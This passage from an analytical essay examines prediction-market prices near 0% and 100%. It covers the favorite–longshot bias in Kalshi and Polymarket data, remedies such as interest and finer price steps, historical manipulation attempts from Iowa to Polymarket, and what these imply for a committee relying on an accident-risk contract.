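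Suppose ten models trade once each against an LMSR. Nine estimate an event's probability at 0.1% and one at 5%, and each has enough money to move the price to its own estimate. The final price is 5% if the model with the 5% estimate trades last and 0.1% otherwise, so anyone who controls the trading order can choose between those prices without placing a bet. An operator can prevent this by randomizing the order, letting the models trade repeatedly and limiting how much each will stake on one estimate.

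Othman and Sandholm used their result to discuss the failure of the 1996 Iowa Electronic Market, a small real-money exchange that the University of Iowa ran for research. The comparison is only suggestive, because Iowa's traders used an order book instead of an automated market maker and could trade again whenever they liked. The exchange also capped each trader's investment at $500, so a few traders who saw an error could not have put much money into correcting it.

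### Interest, loans, finer prices and bundles

Paying interest on positions removes most of the cost of waiting. As of December 2026, Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, including the collateral behind them. The rate can change at any time, and the program covers only US users with an average balance of at least $250. When Kalshi introduced interest, at 4.05%, its *Great deal. Bad graphic design* pointed out that customers no longer had to choose between earning interest at a bank and trading. If traders can earn 4% elsewhere, a rate of 3.5% lowers the highest price at which a one-year contract on an impossible event can go uncorrected from 3.8 cents to about 0.5 cents.

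Polymarket has paid 4.00%, but only on selected long-running questions. In March 2026, there were 13, including the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027. Polymarket said the payments were meant to keep long-term prices accurate, but a contract on an obscure industrial accident would not have received them.

A commenter on the Second Coming essay proposed another solution, letting the prices of YES and NO add up to less than $1. If an impossible event's YES contract cost nothing and its NO contract cost 96 cents, the ratio of the two prices would give the right probability. The platform would need to invest the 96 cents until it grew to the $1 payout, so the proposal amounts to paying interest in a different form.

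Interest would not have kept Harris's price down on election day, because the holders of NO wanted their cash immediately. A loan secured by their contracts would have helped. Manifold has experimented with such loans in play money, where lenders risk little. Lenders of real money would have to allow for wrong rulings, and would lend less against contracts where wrong rulings were likely.

Finer price steps let a price fall to where traders think it belongs. Kalshi's *Subpenny Pricing* gives accuracy near 0% and 100% as the reason for introducing them, and Kalshi's *Fixed Point Migration* describes price grids with steps as small as 0.01 cents. Polymarket introduced quarter-cent steps for World Cup markets in July 2026, but its aim was to tighten spreads in popular markets, not to price rare events.

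Smaller price steps also make some false alarms cheaper to cause. Suppose sellers would accept 0.2 cents each for 10,000 YES contracts but have to ask for 1 cent because the grid has 1-cent steps. To push the price above 1 cent, the contractor has to buy all of them for $100. On a finer grid, he could buy them for $20. The finer grid is still better for the committee, because on the coarse one it could not tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.9% risk even without manipulation.

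Bundling many rare events into one contract moves the price away from zero. If 100 similar plants each have an independent 0.1% chance of an accident this year, a contract that pays if any of them has one should trade at 9.5 cents. With interest at 4%, the price could stay as high as 13.0 cents without being corrected, which implies a risk of 0.14% per plant, while a contract on a single plant could stay at 3.9 cents, which implies a risk of 3.9%. Bundling also makes it harder to exaggerate the average risk. On an LMSR with b at 100, making every plant look ten times as dangerous would mean raising the bundle's price to 63 cents, which costs $90, compared with 90 cents for the same exaggeration on a single plant. Making an average risk of 1% per plant look like 0.1% would cost about $190, slightly less than the $230 for a single plant.

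The bundle is much less useful for a committee that oversees one plant. If an engineer's evidence of a cracked valve raised that plant's risk from 0.1% to 5%, the correct price of the bundle would rise only from 9.5 to 14.0 cents. That rise is barely larger than the error that interest alone could leave uncorrected, and the price wouldn't show which plant had become riskier. The bundle would be more useful to an insurer or a national regulator that needs the average risk across the industry.

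Bundling over time works less well than bundling across plants. An accident at one plant during the next ten years would have a true probability of about 1%, but correcting the price of a contract on it would tie up a trader's money for ten years. If positions earned no interest, the price could stay as high as 33 cents.

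## The favorite–longshot bias

Prices near zero can be too high even without manipulation and even when the contract is about to settle. Gamblers have long lost more per dollar bet on longshots (unlikely outcomes) than on favorites (likely ones). This pattern, the favorite–longshot bias, pushes the price of the accident contract in the direction the contractor wants.

Suppose contracts that cost 5 cents pay out 4% of the time. Buyers lose 20% of their money on average, although the price is wrong by only one percentage point. If contracts that cost 95 cents pay out 96% of the time, the error is the same size, but buyers gain only about 1%. Buyers of longshots can therefore lose heavily even when prices look accurate on a chart.

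For a committee with a threshold of 1%, the return is still the better guide because it depends on the ratio of the true frequency to the price. A return of −20% means longshots pay out four-fifths as often as their prices imply. If the return were −90%, a price of 1% would correspond to a true probability of 0.1%.

Researchers first documented the bias at racetracks. Griffith described it among American bettors in 1949. Ali's 1977 study of more than 20,000 horse races found that bettors overestimated low chances of winning and underestimated high ones, according to *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026).

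### Why longshots might cost too much

The main explanations make different predictions about who loses money and where.

| Explanation | Why longshots would cost too much | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged probabilities | People overestimate small chances | The bias appears on every subject, among makers as well as takers |
| Taste for risk | Buyers accept a poor average return for a small chance of a large gain | The same people keep buying longshots and bear most of the losses |
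| Differing beliefs | The most optimistic traders set the price, even if the average belief is right | Losses fall on different buyers in different markets |
| Market design | Fees, price steps or locked-up money keep sellers away | The bias changes with the platform's rules |

When traders' beliefs differ, a price near zero can be far from their average belief. Manski (2006) modeled traders who each put all their money on the side they prefer. According to *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), when the price in this model is p, the average belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². At 50 cents, that range is 25% to 75%. At 1 cent, it is 0.01% to 1.99%, so the price could be anywhere from about half the average belief to a hundred times it.

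Some explanations of the bias in older forms of betting do not apply to prediction markets. Shin showed in the early 1990s that a monopoly bookmaker would shade the odds to protect himself from bettors with inside information, and that this alone would produce the bias. Bartlett and O'Hara point out that Kalshi's makers cannot set odds this way because they compete with one another. Other theories depend on the pooling of all bets, as at racetracks. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) rules these out because Kalshi and Polymarket use order books.

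### Returns on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 prices from 46,282 Kalshi contracts between 2021 and April 2025, counting both the YES and the NO side. They recorded prices once a day over the last ten days of trading. Two-thirds of the prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

Contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost over 60% on average after fees, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Across all prices, takers lost an average of 31.46% and makers lost 9.64%, although makers gained 2.6% on contracts they bought for 50 cents or more. These averages give a 2-cent contract as much weight as a 98-cent one. Before fees, traders as a group broke even, since one trader's gain is another's loss, but the average contract lost about 20%.

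A 60% loss means that the price was about two and a half times the rate at which longshots paid out. Locked-up money explains little of this, because ten days' interest at 4% a year would distort the price by only about 0.1 cents. The price step may explain more, because Kalshi traded in whole cents during these years. Anyone who bought a contract with a true probability of 0.1% had to pay at least one cent, and so lost at least 90% on average.

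Heavier trading did not remove the bias. Bürgi and colleagues divided the contracts into five groups by volume and found the bias in every group. It weakened over time. Each extra cent of price was associated with 0.048 cents more profit in 2024 but only 0.021 cents more in the first four months of 2025.

To explain the losses, they fitted a model in which traders decide whether to make or take offers according to their beliefs. When they assumed that the average belief was accurate, the model predicted that makers would earn their best returns on cheap contracts, the opposite of what happened. The model fitted well when they assumed that the average belief was 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%.

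Bürgi and colleagues call this misjudgment modest, but it is very large near zero. Under the model, traders would on average believe an event had a 4.6% chance if its true probability were 0.1%, and a 5.4% chance if it were 1%, so they would barely distinguish the two risks. The model was fitted to average returns in price bands ten cents wide, so it is weak evidence about beliefs at 0.1%. It also doesn't account for prices moving in whole cents, which could cause some of the same losses.

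Becker's *The Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a related "optimism tax" that takers pay on Kalshi. Bartlett and O'Hara report that Becker found the effect strongest in sports and entertainment. In their own data, YES contracts about a single company or person were overpriced across the whole price range, not only near zero. Makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in those markets, versus 0.82 cents in markets on broad subjects such as inflation or stock indexes.

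Overpaying for YES is a different mistake from overpaying for longshots, and a contract's wording determines whether the two push its price in the same direction. If an accident is unlikely, both would raise the price of "there will be an accident." For "the safeguard will hold," a preference for YES would raise the price and the favorite–longshot bias would lower it.

### Three answers from Polymarket

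*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examines 588 million Polymarket trades between November 2022 and March 2026 and calculates what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it to settlement. Polymarket lists related contracts under one event, such as an election with a contract for each candidate. The average return on longshots depends on how these contracts are grouped.

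| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents (95% interval) | Payout frequency minus price, below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar | −19.3% (−47.0% to +8.3%) | −0.23 points | +0.83% |
| Every contract | −6.3% (−8.4% to −4.2%) | +0.24 points | +0.28% |
| Every event | +4.1% (+1.3% to +6.9%) | +0.20 points | +0.39% |

The average longshot return was −6.3% when every contract counted equally and +4.1% when every event did. Nearly all of the difference arises because events with many contracts, which count for more in the first average, tended to have worse longshot returns. Counting every dollar equally gives −19.3%, because returns were also worse in the events that attracted the most longshot money.

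In the second row, the average return is negative even though prices were too low on average. This can happen if, for example, half of all contracts cost 1 cent and never pay, while the other half cost 9 cents and pay 12% of the time. The first half lose everything and the second half gain 33%, so the average return is −33%. But the average contract costs 5 cents and pays 6% of the time, so the average price is one point too low.

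The figures measure different things, and none describes the accident contract well. That contract would probably be the only one in its event, and longshots in single-contract events lost 2.3%. However, about two-thirds of all events in the data concerned cryptocurrencies, so the 2.3% figure is little evidence about industrial accidents.

The averages are also fragile, because a single winning contract bought at 1 cent makes up for 99 losing ones. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only contracts scheduled to close at least 90 days before the data ended, the equally weighted return rose from −6.3% to +30.7%. The dollar-weighted loss remained, but its interval in the full sample includes zero. Taken at face value, this loss means buyers paid an average of 1.17 cents for contracts that paid out 0.94% of the time. The difference between the price and the payout rate is small, but they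 fall on opposite sides of the committee's threshold.

### What the explanations leave unexplained

The Polymarket data are evidence against explaining the bias by a simple taste for risk. The tenth of accounts with the strongest past preference for longshots made 26.6% of all purchases below 10 cents in the following month. They lost 22.0% on those purchases, but all other accounts lost 20.3% on theirs, so the losses did not fall mainly on a distinct group of risk-seeking traders. Inexperience does not fully explain the losses either, since accounts at all five levels of experience lost money on longshots.

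Locked-up money is also a poor general explanation for the bias. In some events, Polymarket lets sellers use the same collateral for several contracts, which should make overpriced longshots easier to sell. But buyers lost more on longshots in those events than elsewhere, although the events may have differed in other ways.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe doubt that misjudged probabilities are the main cause of the bias, because the largest errors were in the middle of the price range. Contracts at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, while no error below 10 cents was much more than half a point. But this argument depends on measuring errors in percentage points. In log-odds, the dollar-weighted error below 10 cents was about 0.22, close to the error of about 0.26 at 35 to 40 cents.

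Sports markets provide a stronger objection, because people who misjudge small chances should do so there too. Polymarket's sports longshots returned +2.4% with contracts weighted equally and +18.1% with contracts weighted by dollars, though both intervals include zero. The corresponding returns in politics were −16.3% and −46.2%, and both intervals exclude zero.

Le suggests that sports prices are more accurate because scores, player statistics and injury reports constantly give traders public information. In Le's study of Kalshi, sports prices were close to accurate in the last week of trading. More than a month ahead, when traders have less information, they were too close to 50%. A market on an accident at a plant is more like a market on a distant match, since outsiders may learn nothing new until the accident happens. Becker's result for Kalshi's takers is a reason not to assume that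 sports markets are free of the bias everywhere.

### When favorites cost too much

The bias can also reverse, leaving favorites overpriced. Qiu and Qiu studied Polymarket contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Between December 2025 and May 2026, contracts at 75 to 95 cents were overpriced by about 10 points six hours before the day's temperature peak. Longshots were overpriced by only 0.9 points two days before the peak, and slightly underpriced in the last hours.

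In July 2026, which Qiu and Qiu had held out for testing, betting $10 against each of these favorites during the last 12 hours would have returned 51% after fees. This estimate is based on 184 trades and has a 95% interval of about 2% to 103%. It ignores spreads and the number of contracts on offer, so a trader might not have been able to earn that return.

Le independently found that Kalshi's weather prices were too extreme in the last two days, which makes the pattern more credible for weather. The pattern may not extend to prices close to one, because Qiu and Qiu's range stops at 95 cents. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of Polymarket weather contracts at 90 cents or more roughly broke even or made small gains. Qiu and Qiu's study shows that we cannot assume favorites are always underpriced, but for these reasons it is not evidence that a 99.9% price on a safeguard is too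 high.

### Correcting prices for past errors

If an error is regular, the committee could try to remove it. Le fitted a correction on the log-odds scale to 58.7 million Kalshi trades:

log-odds of the corrected probability = α + β × log-odds of the price.

When α is zero, the probability is further from 50% than the price if β is above 1, and closer if β is below 1. β was 1.83 for political contracts between two days and a month from closing, which turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of 83%. β was 0.69 for weather contracts in their last hour. The table applies both values to low prices, with α set to zero.

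| Price | Corrected with the politics slope, 1.83 | Corrected with the weather slope, 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.8% |

Only the first row lies within the range of Le's data, which excludes prices below 5 cents and above 95 because small price steps distort the log-odds there. Extending the correction beyond that range, as the other two rows do, is dangerous because a price of 1% could become 0.02% or 4%, depending on which past markets the committee thinks are most like its own. Le's model also predicted poorly for subjects left out of the fitting, so it gives no sound basis for choosing a slope for industrial accidents.

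Correcting prices for the bias can add little accuracy, even on the subject the correction was fitted to. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible curve to their weather prices and applied it to the July contracts. On all three of their accuracy measures, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Most weather prices were already nearly right, and the badly overpriced favorites were too few to affect the overall scores much.

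### How the bias helps a manipulator

An observer who sees the accident contract at 1 cent cannot tell from the price alone whether the contractor has been buying. If longshots trade at two and a half times their true probability, as they did on Kalshi, a risk of 0.4% would be priced at 1 cent even if he bought nothing. An observer can therefore mistake the bias for manipulation, and the contractor can blame the bias for a false alarm he created. A sudden rise that similar contracts do not share is better evidence against him, although genuine news about the plant would produce the same pattern.

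Large trades are not a reliable sign of manipulation. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract, so the prices of large trades were less accurate. Rich traders manipulating prices could cause this, but so could rich traders with strong, mistaken opinions. The difference was smaller on Polymarket, and it was not statistically significant once Le accounted for many trades coming from the same market.

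The bias can also give a manipulator people to sell to. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe followed a set of longshots that people had bought by posting offers. These contracts traded 4.9% higher after five minutes and 6.6% higher after a day, but had lost 36.3% by settlement. The contractor might therefore recover some of his money by selling to other longshot buyers after the committee has met, and a bluffer might make a profit. The early gains may overstate what either could earn, because a trade can take place at a seller's asking price that the earlier buyer could not have obtained.

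The plant's owner can even profit from hiding a risk if longshot buyers have overpriced it. Suppose the true probability of an accident is 1.1%, but optimistic traders have raised the price to 3% on an LMSR with b = 100. The owner can lower it to 0.99% by buying $111 of NO contracts, and she expects to make 81 cents. In an unbiased market, she would lose about 0.6 cents on average by hiding the same risk.

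### A correction the manipulator knows

Suppose the committee adopts the political slope of 1.83 and buys the precautions when the corrected probability passes 1%, which corresponds to a displayed price of 7.5 cents. The contractor can calculate this threshold as easily as the committee can. If the true probability is 0.1% and the market has exactly the bias that the correction assumes, the price starts at 2.2 cents. On an LMSR with b = 100, he can raise it to 7.5 cents for $5.54.

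The correction helps somewhat, because without it the 2.2-cent price would have passed the 1% threshold before the contractor did anything. He now has to pay $5.54 to cause a false alarm, about six times the 90 cents it would cost in an unbiased market with no correction. That is still too little to deter someone who wants to sell $10 million of precautions.

A more detailed correction could be easier for the contractor to exploit. If the committee used Le's separate slopes for different trade sizes, the corrected probability would pass 1% at 6.7 cents when the latest trades were large, but at only 2.1 cents when they were for single contracts. The contractor would therefore split his order into single contracts. Le's data do not identify traders, so a correction built on such data would be the same whether the small orders came from one person or many.

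The owner could distort the correction earlier, while the committee is still estimating it. Suppose the committee studies 300 contracts on similar plants, each with a true risk of 0.1% and its own LMSR with b = 100. She could raise every price to 1% for about $270 in total. If nobody moved the prices back, few or none of the contracts would pay out, and the committee would conclude that a price of 1% means a risk of about 0.1%. It would then dismiss a 1% price for her plant even if the risk really were 1%. Keeping the slope secret would not prevent this, and anyone could estimate it from the same public trades.

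The correction could also fail without an adversary, because traders can learn about the bias too. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that the bias survived partly because few people knew about it, and they wonder whether it will last now that they have published their findings. If it disappeared but the committee kept using the political slope, the committee would lower an engineer's well-founded warning of 5% to 0.5% and then not act on it. The same could happen with an ensemble of AI traders, especially if they tended to be overconfident, because the correction would then make their prices even more extreme.

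## Attempts to move prices in real markets

A few economists have deliberately pushed prices in working markets and watched how long the change lasted. Other attempts came from traders whose reasons we have to infer from their orders. Most of these prices started well away from zero or one.

### Experiments on live markets

For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelled them, so the manipulation cost him nothing. The bets visibly moved the odds compared with those on similar horses he had not bet on. They drew slightly more money to the chosen horses, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Camerer concluded that some bettors had taken his bets for information and others had not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. In an earlier version with the same title, Camerer (1996) had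 interpreted the result as a sign that bettors had not been fooled at all.

The average horse in a field of ten has a 10% chance of winning, so these bets were probably made at probabilities closer to zero than most of the election bets below, though still above 1%. Faking inside knowledge is also unusually hard at a racetrack. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, point out that an informed bettor at a track waits until the last moment, because anyone who copies the bet reduces its payout, so a large early bet is weak evidence that the bettor knows something.

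Rhode and Strumpf ran an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Market before the 2000 US presidential election. They made 11 sets of trades, about ten days apart, and used a digit of the Dow Jones index to choose which party to favor. They traded in the evening, when few people were watching, to give the false prices a good chance of lasting. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of the market's total volume.

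Iowa ran two linked markets, one on who would win the most votes and one on each candidate's share of the vote. Rhode and Strumpf tried to move prices 11 times. In the first market, the price had moved by an average of 2.5 cents half an hour after a trade, compared with a typical range of 0.5 cents in the hour before. Across all 11 attempts, the price of the contracts they bought rose by about 4%, but half of that rise disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. When they traded in only one market, the price in the other barely moved, which suggests that traders did not believe there was news. The effect lasted about a day when they traded in both markets at once, as a real insider would. The race was close, so these attempts did not test prices near zero or one.

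The same exchange did produce a badly wrong price near one, but without manipulation. At 1:20 on the morning after the election, television networks announced that George W. Bush had won, and his contract in the winner market rose to nearly a dollar. But the contract paid on the popular vote, which Bush was about to lose, and he was already slightly behind in the vote-share market. By 4:20 he had fallen behind in the official count too. Rhode and Strumpf think traders had misread the contract. The price stayed wrong until later that day, even though the market had about a thousand active traders and anyone who had read the contract correctly could have multiplied their stake many times over within 24 hours.

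### Random shocks to 817 markets

For *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, the economists Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi traded in 817 markets on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They chose at random whether to raise each price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. They compared the average price in the markets where they had raised it with the average in those where they had lowered it.

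| Time after the trade | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 100% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

In markets where somebody had traded during the previous day, 51% of the gap closed within a week, compared with 19% in other markets. The share was 47% for questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site that gave traders a second estimate to compare with the price, and 23% for those that did not. It was 33% for markets with more traders than the median and 17% for those with fewer. Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the 5% level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

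These results seem to contradict the Iowa experiment, where prices recovered in hours. The most likely reason is that the Manifold markets had so little trading. They averaged 27 traders, and their average volume in the day before the experimental trade was 25 units of play money, worth about 25 cents in charitable donations. In simulations by Rasooly and Rozzi, prices also recovered more when there were more traders. Later trades undid about 40% of a five-point shock with 11 traders and 82% with 61. They undid none of it when traders adopted the market price as their own belief. A contract on an accident at one plant would probably resemble a quiet Manifold market more than a presidential election market, and there would be no polls to check the price against.

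The experiment provides little evidence about extreme prices. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where a five-point move in either direction would have cost more than 200 units of play money, or $2. Manifold's market maker is a version of the constant-product design, in which lowering a price from 10% to 5% costs about 13 times as much as lowering it from 50% to 45%. The spending limit therefore removed many markets near zero or one, and a price below 5% cannot fall by five points. In planning a later experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi used 104 of the experiment's markets to model starting prices as a bell curve centered on 50%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. Under this model, fewer than 3% of markets would start below 10% or above 90%.

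That later experiment used real money, in markets that Manifold briefly offered in a currency users could exchange for dollars. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the two economists moved prices in 110 of these markets up or down by four points, at an average cost of $15.72 per trade. The gap between raised and lowered markets fell from 8 points to 5.9 after a day and 4.6 after six days (95% interval roughly 1.8 to 7.5). Prices recovered faster than in the main experiment, but about as fast as in play-money markets with recent trading, so real money made no clear difference. Manifold closed the markets on the day data collection was due to end, so nobody knows how much of the effect would have lasted 60 days.

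### A century of suspicious election bets

People in New York bet openly on elections between 1880 and 1944, and newspapers printed the odds. Betting on the 1916 presidential race reached $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials also bet, and Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic political machine, reportedly kept a betting fund.

Rhode and Strumpf found 46 accusations of manipulation in newspapers. Of these, 19 alleged real bets meant to shift the odds. The other 27 alleged either fake bets between friends or offers that the bettor withdrew as soon as somebody accepted. When newspapers accused Democrats of manipulating presidential odds, the Democrat's price rose about 12 points over two days and then fell back. Accusations against Republicans coincided with a price move of about 2 points that reversed the next day. When state and city races were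 included, the prices that Democrats had allegedly raised were still somewhat high five days later. The candidates whom the alleged manipulation favored were on average slightly above even odds. Some of the accusations may have been false, and some of the price changes may have followed real news.

Fake bets have continued since the New York market ended. The data firm Chaos Labs estimated that about a third of the volume in Polymarket's 2024 presidential market was probably wash trading (Fortune, 2024).

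The sharpest price move in these records was on TradeSports, an online exchange based in Dublin. On October 15, 2004, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes, with a brief rebound on the way. TradeSports said a single investor had caused the fall. Within five minutes of the start of the fall, the price had recovered to a level that Rhode and Strumpf could not distinguish statistically from the earlier one. A month before, the price had taken about 45 minutes to recover from a 13-point drop.

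The October trades involved about $20,000, and the trader would have lost a little over a tenth of that by buying the contracts back immediately. A blogger at *National Review* accused the seller of trying to help Bush's opponent, John Kerry, but the trader's purpose remains unknown. If the aim was publicity, the trades succeeded, because the *Wall Street Journal* covered the fall in price. A full-page advertisement there would have cost $200,000.

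### The man who bought Romney

A trader on Intrade, TradeSports' successor, kept a price wrong for much longer. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) uses records of every trade in Intrade's market on the 2012 US presidential election. One account, labeled Trader B, bet only on Mitt Romney and against Barack Obama, and lost $6.9 million. It supplied about a third of all the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks.

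Trader B posted large standing orders. On the afternoon of election day, there were bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at prices between 28 and 30 cents on the dollar, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 or 71. Pushing Romney's price below 28 meant first selling to all of those bids. Obama's price was rising on Betfair, a larger betting exchange, but hardly moved on Intrade for hours. Trader B spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes that evening. When the orders disappeared at around 9 p.m., Intrade's price quickly jumped to Betfair's.

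Romney's price of about 30 cents was not extreme, but by the evening it should have been falling towards zero. The case shows how someone can stop a price from reaching an extreme. Traders could have corrected the price at a profit by selling for 30 cents a contract that was becoming worthless, but they needed cash that was already on the exchange. Exhausting the offers would have taken more than $100,000, and nobody could transfer that much to Intrade at short notice.

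Rothschild and Sethi considered three motives:

- Trader B may have believed that Romney was underpriced. In that case, Betfair would have been the better place to buy, because Romney was consistently cheaper there, though US residents would have found it harder to use.
- The bets may have been a hedge by someone who stood to lose money if share prices rose, because in 2004 shares had risen along with the Republican candidate's chances. But when Obama did badly in the first debate, share prices fell slightly, the opposite of what such a hedge would require.
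- Trader B may have wanted Romney to look competitive, to encourage donors, campaign workers and voters.

They find the third most plausible, but they have no direct evidence of intent. They also doubt that the plan worked, because other traders could see Betfair's prices and discussed the discrepancy online. An accident contract listed on only one exchange would lack that protection.

### Polymarket since 2024

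In the autumn of 2024, a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket and temporarily raised Trump's odds, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. Polls and statistical models had the race close to even, so the disputed price was in the middle of the range. CoinDesk's *No, Polymarket Whales Aren't Evidence of Prediction Market Manipulation* (2024) accepted that one trader or a small group had probably pushed the price up, and told readers who disagreed with the price to bet against it. DL News quoted the economist Douglas Campbell, who doubted that the price was accurate.

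None of this shows that the trader meant to manipulate prices. The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets* (2024) reports that Polymarket said it had found no evidence of manipulation, though Polymarket had an interest in saying so. Independent experts interviewed for CoinDesk's *U.S. Election Betting* (2024) also saw little or no evidence. The trader's bets made money when Trump won, as a sincere bettor would have hoped, but one election is not enough to tell whether the right price was 50 cents or 60.

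The motive is much clearer in an attempt on September 6, 2024. Polymarket had listed a side contract on which candidate would lead its presidential market for most of the three hours from noon. Trump was slightly ahead that morning, and the side contract on Kamala Harris cost about 3 cents. By Sethi's account, a group of traders then bought Harris and sold Trump in the main market to push her into the lead. One of them wagered about $2.5 million. Someone had spent about $11,000 on 140,000 Harris side contracts, at an average of 8 cents, and stood to gain about $130,000 if she led for long enough.

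This was price manipulation in the main market but outcome manipulation in the side contract, which paid out based on the main market's price. The attempt failed because Harris did not lead for most of the three hours, but the traders got most of their money back and lost only a few thousand dollars. If the side contract had paid out based on the price at a single moment, they would have needed to push Harris ahead only briefly. Sethi argued that such side contracts have no legitimate purpose and that Polymarket should stop listing them. A side contract on whether the accident price will pass 1% would give strangers a reason to cause a false alarm.

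The side contract traded at extreme prices, and it rose from 3 cents to more than 20 as the three hours began. The rise mostly reflected the expected attack rather than good news for Harris.

In February 2026, Sethi noted in *Imperfect Information* that a contract on Jesus Christ returning that year cost about 4 cents, up from about 2. Somebody may have pushed the price up deliberately, but holders of NO who needed cash could have caused the same rise by selling. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports that traders appear to have moved the price of Bitcoin just before Polymarket contracts settled, which is outcome manipulation.

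### Why some distortions last

A large trader's share of the money limits how far he can move a price, as the budget-weighted average showed. How long the error lasts depends on how the other traders form their beliefs. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Bridget Smart, Ebba Mark and colleagues simulated traders who see a noisy signal of public opinion in each round and revise their estimates. A trader's new estimate is

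(1 − s) × new signal + s × old estimate,

where s measures stubbornness. With s at 0.3, the average in the simulations, an old mistake shrinks to 9% of its size after two rounds. With s at 0.9, it takes 22 rounds to shrink to a tenth.

Stubborn traders are slow to notice that a price is wrong. Herding traders, who move their estimates towards the market price, treat the manipulator's trades as evidence. In the simulations, both habits made distortions larger and longer-lasting. The price could also swing back and forth before settling, and might cross a committee's threshold more than once.

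Herding can prolong the effect of manipulation, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the contractor has pushed the accident price from 0.1% to 5% and then stops trading. In each round, the others set the price by averaging their own estimate of 0.1% with the last price. The price falls below the committee's 1% threshold after three rounds if they give the last price a weight of 50%, and after 17 rounds if they give it a weight of 90%.

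The simulations are a poor guide to rare events. Traders began with estimates close to 50%, and the price was meant to track public opinion in a two-way election. An imbalance of orders also moved the price by the same number of percentage points at 1% as at 50%, whereas in an LMSR a given purchase moves the price only about 1/25 as far at 1% as at 50%.

### Limits on how much one trader can bet

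Smart and colleagues suggest that operators consider limits on trade sizes or total budgets where they can enforce them. Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges with such limits, including Iowa, which has a $500 cap, and PredictIt, a US political exchange that allowed $3,500 per market in 2025. Kalshi said in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. Under PredictIt's limit, Trader B would have needed nearly 2,000 accounts to lose $6.9 million.

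Limits work only if the platform knows who owns each account. Press reports attributed the 2024 rise in Trump's price to four Polymarket accounts, which may have belonged to one person. PredictIt restricted each person to one account, but *Understanding market functionality and trading success* (Schmitz and Rothschild, 2019) found that this rule, together with high fees and a ban on automated trading, severely limited what traders could earn. Traders who can earn little have less reason to research a question or correct its price.

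Near zero, a dollar limit favors the contractor, who needs far less cash than the correctors, whereas a limit on the number of contracts treats both sides alike. If nobody on an LMSR could hold more than b/2 contracts, one trader could change the log-odds by at most 0.5, and the contractor would need five accounts to raise the price from 0.1% to 1%. But the engineer who has seen the cracked valve could raise it only to 0.16%, even if she were certain that the true probability was 5%. An operator who sets such a limit is therefore assuming that false alarms are a bigger problem than ignored warnings.

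### From the middle of the range to the extremes

The experiments moved prices by much less than the contractor needs to, once we measure the moves in log-odds.

| Attempt | Change in price | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa winner market, 2000 | 2.5 points, from about 50% | 0.10 |
| Manifold, real money | 4 points, from about 50% | 0.16 |
| Manifold, play money | 5 points, from about 50% | 0.20 |
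| Alleged Democratic manipulation in New York | 12 points, from about 50% | 0.49 |
| Contractor's false alarm | 0.1% to 1% | 2.31 |
| TradeSports, October 2004 | 54% to 10% | 2.36 |

The only real-market move as large as the contractor's lasted a few minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large shocks fade quickly because other traders do not find them credible, whereas their own five-point shocks led to plausible prices. It is unclear which kind of shock a rise from 0.1% to 1% would resemble. The increase is tenfold, but 1% is still a believable chance of an accident, and an observer who thinks in percentage points might hardly notice the change.

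Correcting a price also earns less near zero than near 50%. If the price is 55% and the truth is 50%, a trader who buys NO pays 45 cents for a contract worth 50, an average gain of 11%. If the price is 1% and the truth is 0.1%, the average gain is only 0.9%. More than half of the Manifold shocks survived for 60 days even though the reward for correcting them was around 11%, so a false alarm in an equally quiet market could plausibly last at least as long. However, traders who all agree that accidents are rare should resist the change more strongly, as they did in the simulations.

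Rasooly and Rozzi found no significant difference between raising prices and lowering them. That result should not hold near zero, where a trader who corrects the price earns a far better return if the plant's owner has pushed it down than if the contractor has pushed it up.

Even if prices near zero recover as the Manifold prices did, the contractor can compensate by overshooting. Suppose he wants the price to be 1% after 60 days, when 56% of his push will remain. He has to raise the price to 1.7% at first if that fraction applies to percentage points, or to about 5.8% if it applies to log-odds. On an LMSR with b at 100, raising the price to 1.7% costs about $1.60 and raising it to 5.8% costs about $5.90. The uncertainty about how prices recover therefore makes little difference to someone selling $10 million of precautions.

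## Changing the outcome or the ruling on a nearly settled question

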